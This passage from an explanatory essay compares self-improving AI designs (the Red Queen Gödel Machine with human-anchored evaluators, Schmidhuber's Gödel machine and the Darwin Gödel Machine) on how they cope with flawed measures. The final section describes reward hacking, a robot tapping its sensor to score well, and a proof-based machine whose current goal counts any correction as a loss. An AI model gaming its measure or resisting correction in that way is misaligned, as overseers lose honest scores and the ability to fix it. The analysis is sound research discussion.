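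3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. The system erases every result that depended on a replaced evaluator and keeps the rest. It grades old agents again only when it needs to.

The anchors come from outside the search. They are real accept-or-reject decisions for paper reviewers, marks given by people for graders of Olympiad proofs, and publicly accepted or rejected patches for code reviewers.

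If every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true score on the anchor, the new evaluator's true score is at most 2η below the old one's. With η = 3 percentage points, a replacement could lower the true score by at most 6 points. Comparing the evaluators on the complete anchor set removes this error.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators frozen.

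| Task | Frozen evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, high reasoning effort | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Designing rewards for a jumping robot (score) | 0.306 | 0.365 |

The programming results are the most convincing, because ordinary tests decided whether the code worked. The evolved code reviewer gave the search extra information but never replaced the tests. On Polyglot the gain was small, but the system also used fewer tokens. In the robot task, the system added larger and larger obstacles to the training task and left the evaluator unchanged. All five of its runs produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without the added obstacles.

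The result for papers is larger but harder to interpret. Fixed AI judges that took no part in the search chose which papers to accept, so a writer could not simply have adapted to them. But these judges may still share preferences with the reviewers that guided the search, so their 40.5% acceptance rate doesn't establish that human reviewers would also accept more of the papers.

### Does this answer the objection?

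Iacob and colleagues found that the anchor alone was not always enough, because a reviewer can agree well with past human decisions and still be too generous towards papers written by AI. They collected the AI-written papers accepted by reviewers that had since been replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine writing.

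That is an advantage over a fixed judge, because the system turned a known weakness into training material. But it assumes that a good reviewer should reject every paper in the collection. The designers considered this reasonable, although some of the papers may have deserved acceptance. This approach also changes the standard for choosing evaluators between epochs, so later evaluators can no longer be ranked above earlier ones by a single fixed test.

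The objection therefore now applies to the anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators, rather than to the evaluator itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine may change its evaluator only if the new one does better on the anchor. In both, something that people wrote or collected beforehand has to represent what they want. A set of human decisions is easier to provide than a formula for good science, and people can extend it when they notice a gap. However, past decisions are little help in judging work unlike anything in the collection, which a successful self-improver would eventually produce.

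### A proof about the wrong goal and a score on the wrong measure

The cleaning robot could end up tapping its sensor under either method. A Gödel machine would need to prove from its axioms that tapping raises its score, and it might not find the proof if its designers never described the arm's reach. A system that learns from tests needs no such description, because one of its variants only has to touch the sensor and score well. It can therefore exploit flaws that nobody had thought of. The measure can also mislead without tampering, as in the example by Moser and colleagues where a time-limited score rises while the true score falls.

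The failure is harder to repair in a proof-based machine. Rechecking the proof doesn't reveal the mistake, because every step is valid, and any correction to the machine's goal scores as a loss under its current goal. With the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), people who notice the problem can replace the test and restart the search from an older agent.

Stronger evidence of the same kind would not reveal either mistake. A longer test would confirm that the tapping robot scores well, and a better prover would reach the proof sooner. To find the error, someone has to compare the result with what they wanted, by reading the changed code or looking at the floor.
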